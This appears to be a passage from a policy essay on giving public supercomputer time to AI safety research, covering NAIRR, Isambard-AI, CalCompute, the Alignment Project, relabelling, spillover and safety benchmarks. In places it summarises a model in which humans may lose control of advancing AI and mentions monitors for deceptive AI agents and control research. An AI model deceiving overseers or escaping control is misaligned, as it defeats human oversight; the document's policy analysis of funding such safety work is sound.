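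The NAIRR pilot has partly confirmed the prediction. Nagar and Eaves count 26 corporate and non-profit partners, including credit donors such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The donations are tiny for these companies and bring in no revenue at first. A cloud provider benefits later because researchers write their software for its services and may become paying customers when the credits run out. Nagar and Eaves, who support public compute, are more worried that NAIRR is too small.

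The criticism applies more to the UK's cloud call than to its university-run machines, where no cloud company decides who gets access. Chipmakers still profit from the hardware in those machines.

Tying compute to safety work doesn't by itself make projects independent of the companies that donate credits. A project that tests the safety of Microsoft's products with Microsoft's credits still depends on Microsoft. Where a programme offers both public machines and commercial credits, it should give projects that examine the donor companies priority on the public machines. Tests of closed models are an exception because public machines can't run those models.

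### Science, growth and cash

The simplest objection to tying public compute to safety work is that governments bought these machines for science and economic growth. Nagar and Eaves mention drug discovery and new materials among the fields that could benefit, and many people would rather have a new drug than another way to test chatbots. If Isambard-AI were full, reserving 5% of its annual capacity for safety work would take about 2.4 million GPU hours from other work, enough for 16 of the largest Innovator awards.

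One reply is that safety tools help growth. Kraprayoon cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI and argues that companies need security solutions to enter regulated industries. But if customers will pay more for reliable AI, companies already have a reason to invest in it, so the growth argument works best for the products that need the least help. A better reply is that safety research is also a science, and an official can reserve a small part of the machine for it without abandoning the other sciences.

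A government could also favour public goods without mentioning safety. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, gives companies free access if they commit to publishing their results, according to Nagar and Eaves. This condition would favour an open climate model as much as an open library of attacks on language models. The case for giving safety priority over climate research therefore also depends on the argument about preparing defences in time.

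Another objection is that money would work better than chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists prefer cash to benefits in kind. Fox proposes a Global Alignment Fund, initially backed by governments. Eleven countries have set up AI safety or security institutes or committed to doing so. Fox estimates that global spending on alignment research would rise almost tenfold if each of them gave the fund 1% of its government's research and development spending.

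A fund of that size would do far more than any reserved share of a public supercomputer. But it would need new money and probably an international agreement, while a department that already runs a supercomputer can change its access rules much sooner. Officials who can get the money should offer it, but tying compute to safety work is a reasonable fallback for those who can't.

### Can officials tell what safety work is?

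Officials, like most people, are poor judges of whether an AI system is safe. To tie public compute to safety work, they only have to judge whether a project is safety research and whether it is any good. Research funders ask specialists to help them make similar judgements in fields they don't understand themselves. Kraprayoon suggests going further and recruiting researchers for fixed terms to run small, fast grants, with an annual survey of progress to identify the most pressing problems. Specialists could still back the wrong approach, and fashions can spread quickly in a young field, which is a reason to support several kinds of safety work at once.

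Relabelling is a more serious problem. If safety projects get easier access, applicants will describe their existing work as safety work. Many will have a case, since much ordinary AI research makes models more reliable. Labels are hard to apply even inside one company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every workload so that outsiders can separate capability research from other uses. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

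Tying public compute to safety work can be worthwhile even if some applicants relabel other work as safety research. Suppose safety projects would get 5% of the hours in an untied programme, and relabelled work fills half of a tied pool. Genuine safety projects would get the other half, ten times their share of the untied programme. At worst, the pool would resemble the untied programme it replaced. The main drawbacks are that checking applications takes time and that honest applicants lose places to better writers. An operator that can see what runs on its machine might be able to reduce both problems.

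### Spillover and who pays for safety compute

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, an effect called spillover. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers helped develop it to train AI systems on human judgements, and it then helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. If compute tied to safety work produces many results like this, a government could accelerate the technology it wanted to make safer.

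In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) mainly asks what a leading AI lab should give up when a regulator wants it to do more safety research, but the paper also includes a useful analysis of spillover. The lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so a larger share for safety means a smaller share for customers or capability research. In the baseline, capability research gets 50%, customers get 45% and safety research gets 5%.

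The lab begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, it takes 18 months to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. During that period humans may lose control of the AI, and the danger grows as it becomes more capable. Safety knowledge reduces the danger. If S is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard at each moment is e^(−S) times what it would otherwise be. How fast the lab learns depends on s, the share of compute it gives to safety research:

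learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab can learn from models it already runs. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Raising the safety share of compute from 5% to 14.8% therefore makes the lab learn only 36% faster.

If the compute comes from customers, AI advances on the original schedule, but customers get worse service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline comparison, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than taking a unit from customers.

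The choice then depends on how much the delay harms customers. If all the chips used for capability research can serve customers once the work is finished, the delay harms them a lot, and taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. If none of the chips can, taking compute from capability research does less harm. The two options are equal when customers can use 63.5% of the lab's compute after the work is finished.

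In Gan's main comparison, the regulator can cut customer services by 11.5% over the 18 months. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If enough compute moves from customers to safety work to raise the safety share to a constant 14.8%, the probability falls to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all later danger. If the starting probability is 25%, the early approach lowers it to 14%. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point.

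These results depend heavily on how the lab divides its compute at the start. If capability research takes more than 64%, it becomes the cheaper source of compute, regardless of how much customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. On those figures, the compute should come from capability research, although the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

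Anthropic published estimates of its compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which offer a rough check on the 5% safety share. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety work's share of all the company's compute would be lower.

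The estimate is weak evidence. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and a large training run that week could have changed it considerably. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), includes Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. Safety research could therefore take up a larger share of Anthropic's staff and effort than of its compute, so an official can't judge from the 6% whether Anthropic does too little of it.

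Gan studies uncertainty using 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some, the research is less productive, in some its findings lose value as models get stronger, and in three it also advances capability, an effect called spillover. The regulator has to choose fixed shares before learning which version is true. In the ten versions without spillover, this uncertainty raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main comparison. With spillover, the increase can reach 5.9 points, even when all the chips can serve customers after the finish.

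In Gan's model, when safety work also advances capability, the lab finishes sooner and customers lose less. A regulator who had known about this spillover would have used the savings for even more safety research. Spillover is therefore a reason to find out which safety work causes it, not to give up on safety compute. But if safety research is weak, loses value as models get stronger and has spillover, the chosen shares leave a 98% probability of catastrophe.

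Gan's model applies only indirectly to a public supercomputer. Its regulator controls how one leading lab divides its own chips, whereas the operator of Isambard-AI divides chips among hundreds of outside projects. Any hours the operator gives to safety projects are taken from other scientists, whose losses aren't in the model. Taking compute from those scientists wouldn't slow the leading labs, so it wouldn't give safety research the extra time that is an important part of Gan's calculation. The labs may also ignore what the public projects discover.

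The findings on timing and spillover are still useful. If early safety knowledge protects against more of the danger, a government has a reason to support safety work on its existing machines instead of waiting for the larger ones due around 2030. It should also ask applicants whether their results would help someone build a more powerful model. A new training method that makes models follow instructions better almost certainly would, while a scanner for security flaws probably would not help much.

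### Very small machines

Public computing capacity is tiny compared with that of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, based on the electricity capacity the company has disclosed for its data centres. That is roughly 310 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. In 2025 Nagar and Eaves estimated that the entire NAIRR pilot provided the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s.

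Even one company's safety researchers could have much more compute than a public programme. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development. If OpenAI used half its chips for research and development and gave 6% of those to safety, the same share as Anthropic, its safety researchers would have about 51,000 chips, more than nine times Isambard-AI's total.

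Even a large increase in safety compute might not be enough. In Gan's paper on racing labs, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. Both results come from the same assumed scenario, but they suggest that reserving a share of a university supercomputer for safety work is no substitute for regulating the labs.

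Many safety tools need so little compute that small programmes can still make a difference, especially to teams with nothing like OpenAI's resources.

The small scale also weakens two of the other arguments. A machine too small to affect safety at the leading labs is also too small to speed up their capability research by much, so untied compute is less of a risk. Spillover from a few tied projects is also unlikely to do much harm, unless a project produces a new idea that larger labs can copy. Officials have more reason to worry about wasting scarce compute than about accidentally accelerating AI.

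### When companies pay for auditors

Some assurance work may soon have paying customers. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, making voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits. Under the accord, internal teams check that a company's controls work, independent auditors assess them and a board committee oversees the results. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors.

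A startup that sells audits to these companies has a weak claim on free public compute, because they are some of the richest companies in the world and the startup can bill them for computing. The same goes for a startup selling a security product that large companies already buy.

However, Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no specific amount of compute for safety research. The companies also pay the auditors who assess them, just as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Those ratings turned out to be far too generous. An academic who wants to check whether the auditors' tests detect anything important has no obvious customer for that work, and the companies have little reason to pay for it.

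The timetable leaves another gap, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may have to start work before anyone has agreed what a company must do to pass. Public compute could help researchers develop and compare tests that all the auditors can use, while the companies pay for their own audits.

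## How tightly to tie compute to safety

A government can tie public compute to safety by listing safety among a programme's legal purposes, making it the theme of a call for applications, reserving part of a machine for it, setting up a separate safety fund, or imposing safety duties on everyone who uses the compute. Listing safety as a legal purpose costs nothing but guarantees very little. Reserving part of a machine guarantees GPU hours for safety work but can leave chips idle, and a separate fund needs new money. Duties on users can make other people's AI projects safer, but they don't give safety developers any compute.

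### Writing safety into the law: CalCompute

California's plan for public compute began in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of very large AI models. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed a public cloud computing cluster named CalCompute. The cluster's "primary focus" would have been research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models, along with equitable innovation. A later version replaced this with a looser aim, advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in September 2025 he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which kept the looser wording.

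The new wording makes safety research optional. In SB 53, "safe" is one of four adjectives for the kind of AI that CalCompute should advance. At a minimum, the plan must foster research and innovation that benefit the public and must expand access to computing. A model for forecasting wildfires would serve both aims, so CalCompute could follow the law without hosting any projects on evaluations, monitors or interpretability.

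SB 53 leaves the details to a 14-member consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps). The agency's secretary appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly chooses three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. No seat is reserved for a safety researcher, although several of the members could be one. The consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California. Its report, due by 1 January 2027, must cover costs, funding and governance. It must also cover a process for deciding which users and projects to support, which will matter more to safety developers than the purpose clause.

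SB 53 provides only for a plan for CalCompute, and even that doesn't take legal effect until the legislature funds it, although the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that welcomed the law, announced that it "creates CalCompute". StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that CalCompute dropped out of the state budget during a review in May. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group, explains on its website that the official consortium can't exist without an appropriation. An independent group has therefore formed its own consortium with GovOps's approval and expects to finish a report by the January deadline. Its members include researchers from seven California universities and from Empire AI, New York's public computing programme. The planning is short of money too, and a page on the charitable funding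 site Manifund, *calcompute framework report research funding*, seeks donations to pay for writing the report that SB 53 requires.

GovOps now wants to tie CalCompute much more closely to safety. According to StateScoop, its November 2026 report proposes a publicly owned CalCompute that would let independent researchers test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. Newsom recently signed a law setting up a framework for these organisations. The report also recommends that the state make independent testing mandatory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

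The surcharge is a good idea in principle because AI companies would help pay for outside testing without choosing the testers or the topics. It would work best if verification were mandatory, because a surcharge on a voluntary service would discourage companies from buying it. But the surcharge might not raise much. A 5% surcharge on $100 million of fees would bring in $5 million a year, enough to rent about 1.7 million GPU hours at $3 each. SB 53 calls for a fully owned cloud platform, so California would have to buy most of the hardware before the surcharge had raised enough to pay for it.

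Daniel Romo, who directs the independent consortium, supports GovOps's recommendations but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of what the group is discussing. He is more concerned with giving communities some control over AI. SB 53 is broad enough to allow both approaches. An official can cite a purpose clause to justify favouring safety projects, and although later officials can't easily remove the clause, they can give the compute to something else.

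### Adding rules on access: H.R. 2385

The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (H.R. 2385) would establish NAIRR permanently in law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced it in March 2025, a year after NSF launched the pilot without such a law. The bill gives NAIRR four purposes: advancing AI innovation and capabilities, improving access for researchers and students, increasing the country's research capacity, and supporting the testing, benchmarking and evaluation of AI systems. The last purpose describes much of what safety developers do, so they would have a firmer claim to compute than under SB 53. But the bill does not prioritize testing over capabilities, and NAIRR's managers could divide the compute between the two almost as they liked.

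The bill's rules on access would limit that freedom. When managers decide who gets compute, they would have to consider how much a project concerns privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness. They would also have to give a "significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects that focus mainly on these topics, and give those projects priority whenever demand exceeded supply, as it normally does when compute is free.

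These rules don't guarantee any compute for safety developers. The bill doesn't define "significant percentage", and managers could probably defend either 5% or 30%. The list of favoured topics also ends with a catch-all for any other topic that shows a project is in the public interest. Cancer research surely qualifies, so NAIRR could meet the whole requirement with medical projects. To guarantee compute for safety developers, Congress would need to specify the percentage and remove the catch-all.

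A less prominent provision of the bill would require NAIRR to offer structured access to AI models through an API, much as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2022. Evaluators who test closed models need that access more than a share of the chips. The bill doesn't specify how much funding any of this would receive, although it lets NAIRR accept private donations.

### Making safety the theme of a call

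Officials can favour safety without a new law by making it the theme of a call for proposals, as NSF did with the NAIRR pilot's first call in 2024. The theme can be as narrow as they like. A department worried about AI agents could ask for tools that detect when an agent exceeds its instructions, then choose a different problem six months later.

The UK already plans themed calls on other subjects. DSIT proposed a series of AIRR calls for scientific missions, such as engineering biology, nuclear fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety wasn't among the examples, but adding it would be simple, and each call could offer the medium- or long-term access that a large interpretability project needs.

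A themed call can be small. *London Tech Week 2026* (tenpolicyupdates, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered open-source developers 160,000 GPU hours on AIRR. That is about 0.3% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The same amount would give 16 safety teams 10,000 hours each, or let one interpretability group run eleven GPUs nonstop for 20 months.

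Some calls offer money for a specific tool. In one of its challenges for companies, Sovereign AI seeks ways to reduce the operational risk of particular AI agents, including through monitoring and controls, while helping organisations adopt agents quickly. It favours products that many organisations could use, such as those built on open-source software. Calls like this are a good way to get a monitor that the government already has a use for, but they do less for research with no obvious buyer, such as a study of whether existing monitors miss the most dangerous behaviour.

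The main drawback of a theme is that it lasts for only one call. A startup that forms a month after the deadline gets nothing, and a university can't hire someone for a three-year project on the chance that the theme will return. Narrow calls may also attract too few good applicants, but a department would at least learn this without first reserving millions of GPU hours.

### Reserving part of a machine

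A reserved share is the part of total capacity set aside for a specified kind of user or work. DSIT's Compute Roadmap divides AIRR into three tracks. The general track is for shorter projects by academics, companies and public bodies, and has a simple application process. The mission track runs the themed scientific calls. The strategic track gives dedicated capacity to AISI and Sovereign AI, which each decide how to use their share. BIST, the department that took over AIRR in 2026, is responsible for the rest.

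Outside developers can't apply for AISI's capacity, even for safety work. AISI uses it to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and analyse the risks of the most advanced systems. Outsiders benefit indirectly when AISI shares what it builds, such as Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. A startup that wants to train its own monitor has to apply through the general track, wait for a suitable call, or persuade Sovereign AI to support it.

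Sovereign AI offers a small number of startups it considers strategically significant up to a million GPU hours each, enough to run 114 chips for a year. The first six companies received more than 3 million hours between them, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). They include Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology, and Doubleword, which helps people run AI tasks more cheaply. A safety startup can apply too, but it has to compete with companies like these.

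Over three months, startups asked the Sovereign AI Fund for 67 million GPU hours, with an average request of about 335,000. The scheme runs on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The requests came to more than five times what the machine could supply in those three months. Some of the projects would run for longer, but even a third of the hours requested would have filled the machine.

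The government responded by doubling the compute available to startups. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the original offer at around £20 million a year. If a GPU hour is worth £2 to £4, the original offer was 5 million to 10 million hours a year, or about 10% to 21% of Isambard-AI's annual maximum of 47.7 million. Doubling it would give startups roughly 21% to 42%, still less than a third of the hours they had requested. DSIT's successors could start a safety reserve small in the same way and expand it if good applicants appeared.

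The table shows what a 5% reserve, about 2.4 million GPU hours a year, could support if all of it went to one kind of use.

| Use | GPU hours each | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small monitor, with 100 trial runs | 330 | About 7,200 |
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 238 |
| Largest Rapid Access award | 20,000 | 119 |
| A shared copy of Llama 3.1 405B, loaded all year | 96,000 | 24 |
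| Largest Sovereign AI startup award | 1,000,000 | 2 |

The same reserve could support more than a hundred small teams or two ambitious startups. Most safety tools need little compute, so many small awards would usually be better. The reserve is about as large as AIRR's whole partition on the Zenith supercomputer, whose 256 GPUs could supply 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* gives £36 million as the cost of expanding AIRR at Cambridge. A separate safety machine of that size would therefore cost tens of millions of pounds, while a reserve on an existing machine would cost the government almost nothing extra but leave fewer hours for other users.

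Officials have to specify what the 5% is a percentage of. Suppose maintenance and gaps between jobs take 20% of Isambard-AI's maximum, and AISI and startups get 30% of what remains. Five per cent of the rest is 1.3 million hours, little more than half the headline figure. The definition also matters as AIRR grows. If it grows twentyfold by 2030 as planned, a 5% reserve will then equal the whole of AIRR in 2025, which might be more than safety developers can use. It would be better to fix the reserve for a year or two and then review it.

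Unused supercomputer time also can't be saved for later. If safety projects used only half of a 2.4-million-hour reserve, the other 1.2 million hours would be wasted unless the operator released them. The operator could let other people run short jobs on idle chips, as long as safety projects could interrupt them. Reviewers on the general track might also start sending every safety project to the reserve, making it a limit instead of a minimum. Letting safety developers apply to both would prevent this.

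No reserve is completely secure, because DSIT's principles also allow the government to use AIRR for urgent needs, including public health threats and security emergencies. When the machine is full, that means pausing someone's work, and the principles don't specify whose. Users could limit the damage by saving their progress regularly, and BIST could promise to return any hours they lost. BIST should also decide in advance whether a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model counts as an emergency. If it does, safety developers might sometimes need other users' work to be paused so they can use the machine.

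### A separate fund: the Alignment Project

AISI supports outside researchers through a separate fund, the Alignment Project. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* reports that the fund launched in July 2025 with £15 million in backing and offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud credits, and venture capital from private investors. By the end of the first round, it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. It had received more than 800 applications, so about one in 13 succeeded.

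The money comes from an unusual mix of public and private sources. The public funders include AISI, UKRI, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The companies contributing are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The rest are mostly charities and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The fund invited new partners to contribute grants, compute or venture capital, and OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian institute joined after the launch.

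The fund can help people who normally couldn't use a national supercomputer. AISI's *How to apply* invited applications from universities, startups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world. AISI designs a package for each successful project, which may combine cash for salaries, compute credits and advice from expert researchers, so a team that needs an engineer more than chips can ask for money to hire one. The process was also quick. Applicants had six weeks to submit an outline, and those who passed the first stage had four weeks to improve their proposal with help from a research sponsor. AISI aimed to announce decisions in November, less than four months after the launch.

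Some of the terms suit large institutions better. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their progress, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can wait for the money, but a three-person startup may have to borrow to pay salaries. Companies also face additional terms from the funders, according to *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official grant notice.

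The fund supports only research on alignment and control, meaning ways to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and to stop systems that do. It would cover a monitor that catches deceptive AI agents, but probably not a test for whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, even though hospitals might need that test sooner. This narrow focus helps AISI's experts judge proposals in a field they know, but a government that relied on the fund alone would leave out many safety developers.

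Its venture capital raises a similar issue because investors expect a return. Their money suits a company with a product to sell, such as a security scanner for banks. They have little reason to fund a free set of tests, even if every bank would benefit. The UK government says Sovereign AI gets a right of first refusal on future investments in several AIRR recipients, which gives the government a commercial interest in them. That may be a fair exchange for a million free GPU hours, but it is another reason to judge public-interest tools separately from startups with good financial prospects.

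At £2 to £4 a GPU hour, the £5 million in credits would buy 1.25 million to 2.5 million hours, between about half and all of a 5% reserve on Isambard-AI. The grant notice describes AWS as the supplier of the fund's compute, so AISI relies on a cloud company to support outside researchers while it keeps its own public capacity for itself. AISI could ask BIST for some AIRR hours to give its grant recipients, so that researchers who study Amazon's products would have an alternative to Amazon's credits.

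### AI companies as funders of safety research

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to fund alignment research because they need the results, and they can offer researchers model access that governments can't. A joint fund also eases the public goods problem, because the companies share the cost. Since these companies create the risks, it would be odd for a government to refuse their money.

The danger is that companies influence which research gets done. A panel that excludes the applicants' research sponsors makes the Alignment Project's final decisions, but each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. An AI company could influence the research without blocking any project, by consistently preferring work on techniques it plans to use and leaving criticism of its products to others. Applicants may anticipate this and avoid such criticism. The fund's rules don't prevent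 either, though there is no public evidence that either has happened.

The fund benefits from the expertise of its advisory board, which includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Zico Kolter. But Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so not all the advisers are independent of the companies that finance the fund.

A stricter arrangement would put company money into a common pool and let only public funders and independent experts choose the projects. Companies could still comment on whether an experiment was technically possible. They might give less on these terms, and they could stop giving. California's proposed surcharge would avoid that problem because companies would have to pay whether or not they liked the research.

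The Alignment Project may also show how fragile a voluntary fund is. AISI has closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A fund needs its backers to agree to each new round, whereas a reserve on a supercomputer can continue for as long as the machine does.

### Safety duties on every recipient

Governments can also require basic safeguards from all users of public compute, whatever they are building. H.R. 2385 would have NAIRR set requirements on privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness, review applications against them and audit the research. New users would get training on the same subjects. Companies that use EuroHPC must publish their results (Nagar and Eaves), which shows that companies will accept conditions in return for free compute.

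Unlike the other approaches, such duties cover capability research. A reserve for safety projects doesn't affect a startup that uses a million public GPU hours to train a powerful general-purpose model. A duty could require that startup to test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

Auditing every project for safety would mostly create paperwork. Most users of public compute do work like classifying galaxies or modelling proteins, and a safety review would usually find nothing. At two working days per audit, auditing the NAIRR pilot's 800 or more projects would take over seven person-years. H.R. 2385 guarantees the NSF office in charge of NAIRR only three full-time staff, though the office could delegate much of the work to an outside operator. Rushed reviewers would probably check only whether applicants had filled in a form.

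It makes more sense to put heavier duties on the few projects that train large general-purpose models. One way to identify them is by the amount of computing in a training run. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its rules on the most advanced AI models, but copying it would be useless here. Assume that each of Isambard-AI's chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same rate as an H100 in the earlier example of a small monitor. In a year, the whole machine could perform:

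5,448 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds = 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations

Even a project that used every chip would need almost a year and a half to reach the threshold. A limit of 10²³ operations would be more practical. A training run of that size takes about 69,000 GPU hours, so the heavier duties would apply to some large startup awards but never to a Gateway or Rapid Access project. Officials would still need discretion over small projects with obvious dangers, such as a model that helps design viruses.

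Well-chosen duties for compute recipients can also help safety developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that NAIRR users should share their models. A narrower rule could require startups with the largest awards to let approved testers examine their models before release. Evaluation teams would get models to study, and the startups would get a free check of their work. Testers would have to protect the startups' secrets, and startups shouldn't be able to choose only testers they expect to be lenient.

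### Starting with the machine a government has

H.R. 2385 combines a purpose clause, a reserved share, priority for safety projects and duties on users, and other governments could do the same. A department that owns a supercomputer but has no new money could begin with a themed call for proposals offering a few hundred thousand GPU hours, and attach heavier duties to its largest awards at the same time. It could ask AISI or a similar body to help choose the projects, then set the reserved share based on how much compute the good ones used.

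If they used 500,000 hours, a 5% reserve on Isambard-AI would be almost five times too large. If they used all the hours on offer and reviewers had to reject good projects, the department would have a much stronger case for taking time from other scientists. It would also know whether the rejected teams had needed chips at all or would have benefited more from a grant.

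## Defining safety work and checking that compute is used for it

A department that runs a themed call or reserves part of a machine has to decide which projects count as safety work, and later check whether the winners used their compute for what they proposed. A vague definition makes both harder, because nobody can show that a project has strayed from its purpose if that purpose was unclear.

### Two definitions

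NSF and the Department of Energy opened the first NAIRR call in January 2024 and kept it open until 1 March, according to Dillon (2024) of the San Diego Supercomputer Center. In its instructions to applicants, the NAIRR Pilot listed five kinds of research it wanted:

- testing and evaluating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
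- making models harder to attack
- finding ways to assure that models follow societal values and safety guarantees

Applicants could also propose work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that was not on the list. Reviewers could also consider projects in fields such as healthcare, but only as a second priority. They judged proposals on six criteria, including fit with the theme and whether the team was ready to start.

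The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, uses a stricter definition of safety work for the computing cluster it lends to researchers. CAIS accepts only projects that focus on the safety of machine learning, and it particularly wants work on transparency and on making language models resist attack. It excludes anything that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. It also excludes "work that improves safety as a consequence of improving general capabilities".

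The exclusion matters because almost any improvement to a model makes some failures rarer. A model that reasons better will make fewer mistakes when it gives medical advice, so a team training one could apply under NAIRR's second aim. CAIS would reject that team because every AI company is already trying to make its models reason better.

### What became of NAIRR's safety theme

NSF intended the first theme to be temporary. In its launch statement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, it promised a second, broader call that spring. The call opened on 6 May 2024 with 13 focus areas, listed in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne supercomputing centre in Illinois. One area combined AI safety with reliability, security and privacy. Others included cancer treatment, manufacturing and the management of farms and water supplies. Safety had therefore lost its priority about eight months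 before Donald Trump returned to office.

The wording changed after the new administration took office. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the September 2025 competition to run the new operations centre, cited Trump's AI Action Plan and already used the current goal of interpretability, security and trust. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that by January 2026 the pilot had six focus areas for research, none of which mentioned safety. Interpretability, security and trust were listed on the same line as AI methods for scientific discovery.

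Most safety developers' work still fits that list. A jailbreak detector is security work, and the pilot's examples of suitable projects include benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust". Interpretability also has new support as one of three themes in AI Forge, a national security research programme that NSF runs with DARPA.

Bias audits and work on societal values have lost the most. Their developers now have to argue that the work improves "trust", and they have some reason to worry. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that in April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, including some for deepfake detection. These were cash grants rather than NAIRR allocations, but NSF also leads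 NAIRR.

Officials can protect a scheme from some of this by describing activities instead of using words that go in and out of political favour. "Tests of whether an AI model helps people commit fraud" would probably have fit all three versions of NAIRR's priorities.

### Relabelling and spillover in a single project

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that it is hard to stop applicants from relabelling capability research as safety work, because the two often need the same chips and skills, and reasonable people disagree about which one a piece of work mainly helps. The paper predicts the most trouble where a funder gives out a lot of money under a broad or unclear definition of safety work.

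An applicant can relabel a project as safety work without being dishonest. "AI safety via debate" (2018) proposes a safety method in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. It presents the method as a way to teach AI complex human goals, but also describes how it could make image classification more accurate. An applicant could truthfully emphasise either use. Experts also disagree about which work mainly improves safety. Guest and colleagues list several kinds of work that, in their view, reduce risk much more than they increase usefulness, and admit that some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples.

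Spillover can happen even when a team does the safety work it promised. In 2023, a group working on models that can handle longer texts wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Officials reading the earlier interpretability proposals could not have predicted this. Guest and colleagues suspect that such side effects add little, because so many people already work directly on making AI more capable. It therefore seems reasonable to mark a project down for spillover only when the applicant's plan suggests it.

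Guest and colleagues suggest that applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk in particular, and that experts then try to find flaws in the explanation. They also want public funders to favour projects that reduce risk a lot relative to how much they increase usefulness, because companies will pay for usefulness anyway.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A reviewer might hope to avoid these arguments by asking applicants to improve a score on a safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether such scores measure anything different from general capability. They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the results on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests that best separates the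 models:

capability score = w₁ × (result on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on test 12)

That single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. They called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

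| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
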